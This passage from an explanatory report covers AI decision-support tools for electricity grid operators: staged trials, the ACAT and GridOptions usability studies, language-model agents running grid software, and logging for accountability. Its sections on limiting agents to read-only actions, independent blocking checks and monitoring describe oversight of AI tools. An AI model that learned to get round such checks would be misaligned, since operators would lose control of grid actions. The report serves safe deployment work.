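The risk of a rare disaster can reverse that conclusion. If one recommendation in 100,000 would cause a $500 million blackout, and operators would catch 40 percent of those too, requiring their approval is worth another $2,000 per recommendation. Yet 20,000 recommendations would have an 82 percent chance of including no such case, so a good record is not enough to justify wider authority. The company also needs a separate check that blocks the disastrous action, as a conflict monitor does at a junction.

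| Step | Who acts | Test before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | Nobody | No plan breaks a physical limit, the tool solves at least as many problems as operators did, and it flags the planted data faults |
| Shadow running | Operators, without the advice | Output arrives on time in 99 percent of cases over a season that includes bad weather, and blind reviewers rate it no worse than operators' plans |
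| Advisory mode | Operators, with the advice | Operators do better with the advice than without it, and reject at least 90 percent of the bad advice in the simulator |
| Limited authority | The tool, for one kind of reversible action | Before each extension: no breach of the hard limits, and operators can still do the job by hand in a drill |

The percentages are only examples, but the company should set its own before the trial starts, because a team that has spent three years on a tool can find a reason to accept almost any result. A new version of the model should go through replay again, and probably shadow running as well.

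### A recommender tested on one engineer

Researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested ACAT, an early tool for advising operators when contingency analysis predicts overloads. It uses a neural network to recommend a series of actions to prevent the overloads.

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes how to measure the effect of AI advice and reports a trial of the method with one pilot participant. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) also had one participant, so the two papers together provide evidence about at most two people.

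The researchers measured workload by the variation in time between heartbeats, which decreases when someone is thinking hard. They measured trust on a five-point scale with a questionnaire about beliefs, such as whether the system was reliable and understandable, and feelings, such as faith in it and attachment to it.

Performance was harder to measure, because operators can prevent an overload in several acceptable ways. The methodology paper proposes three scores: the time taken, a penalty for the amount of switching and rescheduling, and a penalty for anything the plan leaves outside its limits. If one line is still 12 megawatts over its limit and another is 5 over, that last penalty is 17. A fast plan that reschedules half the power stations in the region would score well on time but incur a large penalty for rescheduling.

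The usability experiment had one participant, a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities. Over three part-day sessions in a simulated control room, he played three roles that different people would normally fill. He solved each of six scenarios once with ACAT and once without, on different days. Each trial lasted about ten minutes.

ACAT did not help him. He was slightly faster and took slightly fewer actions without it, but neither difference was statistically significant. Six pairs of trials provide only weak evidence, since all six would have to favour the same side to pass the usual 5 percent threshold on a simple sign test. Signs of mental effort appeared a little earlier in the trials with ACAT. Wenskovitch and colleagues suggest that he may have been putting effort into judging advice he distrusted.

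His average trust ratings for ACAT ranged from 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5. In most scenarios he trusted it less than the operations manual on every measure. (The paper reports five of the six scenarios in one sentence and implies four in the next.) One exception arose because he also had little trust in the manual.

The engineer often disregarded ACAT's recommendations, so he worked mostly from the manual whether or not he had the tool. The experiment is therefore not a fair test of whether ACAT's advice was good.

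Some of his distrust was reasonable. ACAT identified equipment by bus number, but operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation. A developer could fix that quickly, and a day of shadow running on an operator's desk would probably have exposed it. ACAT also tended to recommend actions that did not match normal procedures, which is harder to interpret because such an action could be a better solution or could ignore something the procedures' writers knew. The researchers did not report how many recommendations were correct, so nobody can tell how much of his behaviour was under-reliance.

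The researchers concluded that explaining a tool better may not be enough to earn trust, and that developers should also consider improving its performance. This seems right, because an operator who understood why ACAT recommended an impractical action would still have no reason to take it. ACAT was early in development, and the team planned a larger study with several engineers.

### Switching plans at TenneT

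TenneT, the company whose readings froze in 2019, has gone further and put an AI tool called GridOptions in a control room. The tool deals with congestion, which occurs when power flows would exceed what a line or transformer can carry. Operators can relieve congestion by paying power stations to change their output, but it is often cheaper to switch equipment so that the power takes a different route.

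Suppose two parallel lines supply a substation whose customers use 300 megawatts. Power divides between the lines according to how easily it flows through each, and the first carries 200 megawatts, above its limit of 180. The lines and customers connect to two conductors called busbars. If operators separate the busbars, with one line and some of the customers on each, the first line might supply 170 megawatts and the second 130. This removes the overload without changing any power station's output, but a fault on either line would then immediately cut off the customers on its busbar.

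The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of switches. Twenty switches that can each be open or closed give 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. A simulator that checked ten a second would need 29 hours to try them all.

GridOptions looks up to 24 hours ahead using quality-diversity optimisation, a type of search that keeps good plans of different kinds, whereas an ordinary optimiser returns only the plan with the best score. One plan might need a single switching action and leave the busiest line at 97 percent of its limit, while another needs five actions and brings the line down to 85 percent. An operator who knows that this week's wind forecasts have been poor may prefer the second plan for its larger margin.

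Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, describe how operators use it:

1. The operator chooses the day and the version of the forecast data.
2. A table shows the default strategy. The operator finds the congested hours, then opens a more detailed table to see which equipment is overloaded and by how much.
3. The operator adds the tool's alternative strategies to the table, picks the most promising and checks the same details for it.
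4. A drawing of the substation shows exactly what to switch.

The operator makes the decision and carries it out, and GridOptions can't switch anything itself. Its designers wanted to avoid a plain choice between accepting and rejecting, because showing evidence for and against several options should reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. This is plausible, since an operator has to look at three plans to compare them, but operators could also get used to taking the top plan.

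The evaluation covered all eight of the tool's users, who were senior operators, but only three of them took part in every measurement.

| Measure | Operators | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in 11 set tasks | 8 | 90 |
| Trust in AI tools | 8 | 69 |
| Usability | 3 | 92 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0 |
| Similarity in how operators used the tool | 3 | 99 |

All eight operators finished the tasks, four of them without help. Two needed help only with the substation drawings, and the other two asked for help more often. As a group, they had little experience with AI and were neutral about relying on it, but positive about its potential in their work.

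The usability and workload scores deserve less weight. The researchers picked two of the three operators because they had done very well in the set tasks, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the results, and added a third, who had done less well, as a check. A workload score of zero suggests the test was too easy to show how the tool would perform on a difficult shift. The first two authors also worked for TenneT, so the company was partly evaluating its own work.

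Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the AI never gave poor advice during the test. The test therefore shows that operators can use GridOptions and mostly like it, but not whether the design reduces over-reliance, as it was meant to. The researchers add that people who trust the tool less might check it more, and that a stressful situation could change the results.

The operators used the tool almost exactly as its designers expected, but sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew what to switch. This is sensible for an expert with a familiar plan, but it would be risky if the tool proposed a slightly different plan that looked like the usual one. A simulator exercise could test whether operators would notice the difference.

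### What is in use in late 2026

Many announcements about AI and the grid concern plans, or tools that never touch an operating decision.

| Stage | Example | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| In use | Forecasting and maintenance tools at many utilities | Predicts demand or ranks equipment for repair |
| In a control room by 2025 | GridOptions at TenneT | Proposes switching plans |
| Laboratory test, 2022 | ACAT | Recommends actions to prevent overloads |
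| Funded development | US Department of Energy projects | Would advise operators in real time |
| Plan | NESO's data and AI strategy | Would process text, fill in reports and later support operators |
| Mostly experimental | Language-model agents | Run grid software and combine the results |

Leyli-abadi and colleagues call GridOptions the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission company's control room, while the later evaluation calls it one of the first. It has eight users, which is a small start for a continent's grid. The American funding that Larson reported in July pays for development, and a funded project may take years to reach an operator.

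In Britain, NESO commissioned an independent review of how its control room schedules and dispatches power. In the summer and autumn of 2025, consultants analysed data, examined procedures and sat with engineers on shift. They made 33 recommendations for coping with the grid of 2030, which NESO grouped into five initiatives, including a data and AI strategy.

NESO justifies the strategy by saying that the growing number of units and the volume of data will soon exceed "un-aided human cognitive capacity". It gave no measurement of that capacity at its January 2026 forum, but the claim is believable for a control room that issues nearly five instructions a minute. As modest first steps, NESO wants to set common formats for its data, explore language models and other text-processing tools, and fill in reports automatically with checks for missing or wrong entries. It is also looking at new control-room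 roles to manage data and help train AI models.

Starting with the data makes sense because many of the failures in Ohio, Germany and California began with bad inputs. But if, as NESO argues, engineers can't take in all the data without AI, they can't check the AI by doing the same work themselves.

How easily operators can catch an AI tool's mistakes depends on the task. Finding a good switching plan among a million may take hours, but checking one takes a single simulator run, so an engineer with a separate simulator and good data can catch a bad plan. But the only sure way to find out what a summary of 200 shift notes left out is to read the notes. Operators could therefore find a text tool's mistakes harder to catch than those of a tool that proposes switching, even though text tools may seem the safest place to start because they control nothing.

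### Agents that run grid software

An AI agent built on a language model works in a loop, taking in information, deciding what to do, calling other software, reading the result and deciding again. An operator might ask whether a crew can take a line out of service tomorrow from 10:00 to 14:00. The agent could fetch the demand forecast, load the network model, remove the line from the model, run the contingency analysis and write a short answer.

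The agent could save an engineer an hour of moving data between programs, but it can go wrong at any step. It might load yesterday's network model or remove the wrong one of two lines with similar names, and the simulator would then produce correct results for the wrong case. It might also overlook an overload in a long table.

Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, surveyed research on agentic AI in power systems and three other fields. They warn that errors can build up as an agent repeats its loop and that some actions can't be undone. When agents work together, one agent's small mistake can spread to the others. They found the same gaps in all four fields: few safety guarantees for unfamiliar conditions or attacks, no standard tests of trustworthiness, little formal checking or monitoring during operation, and inadequate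 human oversight.

The effect of accumulated errors is easy to underestimate. If an agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time and a task takes ten steps, it completes the whole task correctly only

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82 percent

of the time. If software checks each step and catches half of the errors, the figure rises to about 90 percent. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never notices its own, so a good agent could do better. An agent that misunderstood the request at the start could do much worse.

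Some of the checks are simple and don't require anyone to understand the language model. Before the agent answers, ordinary software can confirm that the network model is today's, that the line removed is the one the operator named, and that the answer includes every overload in the simulator's output.

Al-Refai and colleagues also distinguish an explanation that gives testable evidence from a story that merely rationalises the outcome. Language models write such stories convincingly. An operator who reads "the outage is safe because nearby lines have ample capacity" learns less than one who sees that the busiest line would reach 91 percent of its limit and can check that figure through a link to the simulator run.

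For now, a sensible limit is to let agents read data and run simulations but not send commands. An agent could still give bad advice, but the advice would do harm only if an operator acted on it. A company that wants to go further should also define the conditions the agent was tested for, and have separate software stop it outside them. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, an earlier proposal by Marot and his co-authors at RTE improves on this because their assistant would warn operators in advance when it had low confidence in its actions. For example, a warning at 13:00 about low confidence at 14:00 would give operators time to make a plan by hand.

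### What a utility can reconstruct afterwards

After an incident, investigators need to know what the AI had read and what it recommended. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) believes that most utilities could not work this out. This is one person's opinion, but it is consistent with the difficulty NESO has had in explaining even its human engineers' dispatch decisions.

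Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, explains that AI systems are hard to reproduce because the models can be nondeterministic (the same input may give different outputs) and because their behaviour also depends on data, configurations and policies. A utility that records only "model version 3.2" may therefore be unable to recreate the advice its operator saw. If an outside company runs the model, that version may no longer exist when the investigation begins.

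American regulators have started to ask how utilities use AI. In March 2026, Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson of the Arizona Corporation Commission opened a formal inquiry and asked electricity, gas and larger water companies to take part (*Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry*, 2026). EEPower's *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need to Prove* argues that the practical issue is what a utility can show about what its systems do, how it logs their actions, and who is accountable for failures.

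New York went further on 17 September, when its Public Service Commission ordered gas, water and electricity companies to report twice a year on how they use AI and what kind it is, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) describes this as an audit. The first reports were due in 60 days, in mid-November, according to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026). The uses that prompted the order include inspections, outage management and customer service.

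An inventory is a sensible first step, because a regulator can't supervise tools it doesn't know about. But an inventory wouldn't help anyone investigate a particular bad decision. A utility could correctly report that it uses machine learning to predict outages and still have no record of what the model predicted on the night of a storm.

In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the state's regulator to make utilities report the purpose of each AI system and its level of human oversight, including for grid operations, according to Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe*. As evidence of the risk, they say that recent wildfires in California were ten times bigger than forecast by an AI system that a utility there used. Without the forecast's inputs, an investigator could not tell whether the model was poor, the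 data were wrong or the weather was exceptional, and each would need a different remedy.

### A log for each recommendation

Al-Refai and colleagues list requirements for accountability, including a trace of the software an agent used, logs that reveal tampering, and records of which policies were in force. A minimal control room log could have the eight fields below, shown with invented entries.

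| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and problem | Friday 09:42: keep line 7 within its limit from 14:00 to 18:00 |
| Data read | Every measurement and forecast, with its source and time. Line 4: "in service", last updated 08:55 |
| Versions | Tool 3.2, Thursday's network model, settings file 41 |
| Software called | Simulator run 1182, with its full inputs and results |
| Advice | Separate the busbars at substation B, putting line 7 at 94 percent of its limit. Two alternatives |
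| What the operator saw | Warnings shown, screens opened, and for how long |
| Decision | Accepted at 09:42:08. A reason is required only for a change or rejection |
| Outcome | Line 7 reached 108 percent at 15:10 |

The log has to record both the advice and the data exactly as the tool received them. Running the model again might produce different advice, and if staff have since corrected the database, it would no longer show the original mistake. An ordinary laptop could store a month of these entries. At one megabyte each, the 200,000 actions NESO took in June 2026 would need about 200 gigabytes.

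Suppose the tool had given the same advice on Tuesday. The operator accepted it on both days, and both times line 7 reached 108 percent and the company had to pay power stations to relieve it. A record of only the advice, the decision and the outcome would be the same for both days.

| | Tuesday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the error | Wind power rose 400 MW above the forecast | The tool treated line 4 as in service, but it had failed at 08:56 |
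| Information at the time | The forecast was current and a second forecast agreed with it | A warning said line 4's status was 47 minutes old, and the alarm list showed that it was out |
| What the operator did | Spent four minutes on the flows and the alternatives | Accepted after eight seconds and opened nothing |
| Rerun with what was known at the time | The same plan was still the best | With line 4 out, the plan overloads line 7 |
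| Conclusion | Justified acceptance | Over-reliance |

The operator could not have known about the wind on Tuesday, so the remedy is a better forecast or a larger safety margin. On Friday the operator could have caught the error, so the company should talk to the operator, but it should also ask why the tool was allowed to base a recommendation on a stale reading.

An operator who accepts a plan in eight seconds may have studied it an hour earlier, just as TenneT's operators skip a drawing they already know, so the short time doesn't prove carelessness. If a manager punished fast acceptances, operators would soon open every screen and leave it open for a minute, and the log would become useless for spotting over-reliance. The short time is a reason to ask the operator what happened, but the evidence on the alarm list settles whether the operator was careless.

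The same log can reveal a risky habit before it causes damage. Suppose the warning about line 4 appears on another day, the operator again accepts the advice in eight seconds without opening the warning, and the line turns out to be in service. The advice was right, so this doesn't count as over-reliance, but the operator took the same risk as on Friday. A company that reviews only the recommendations that went wrong will miss this. Reviewing a random sample of accepted advice, perhaps 20 entries a week, would find such cases. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that software could also show operators patterns in their own decisions, so that they notice their biases themselves. In this example, the log could be used to show the operator how many warnings went unopened.
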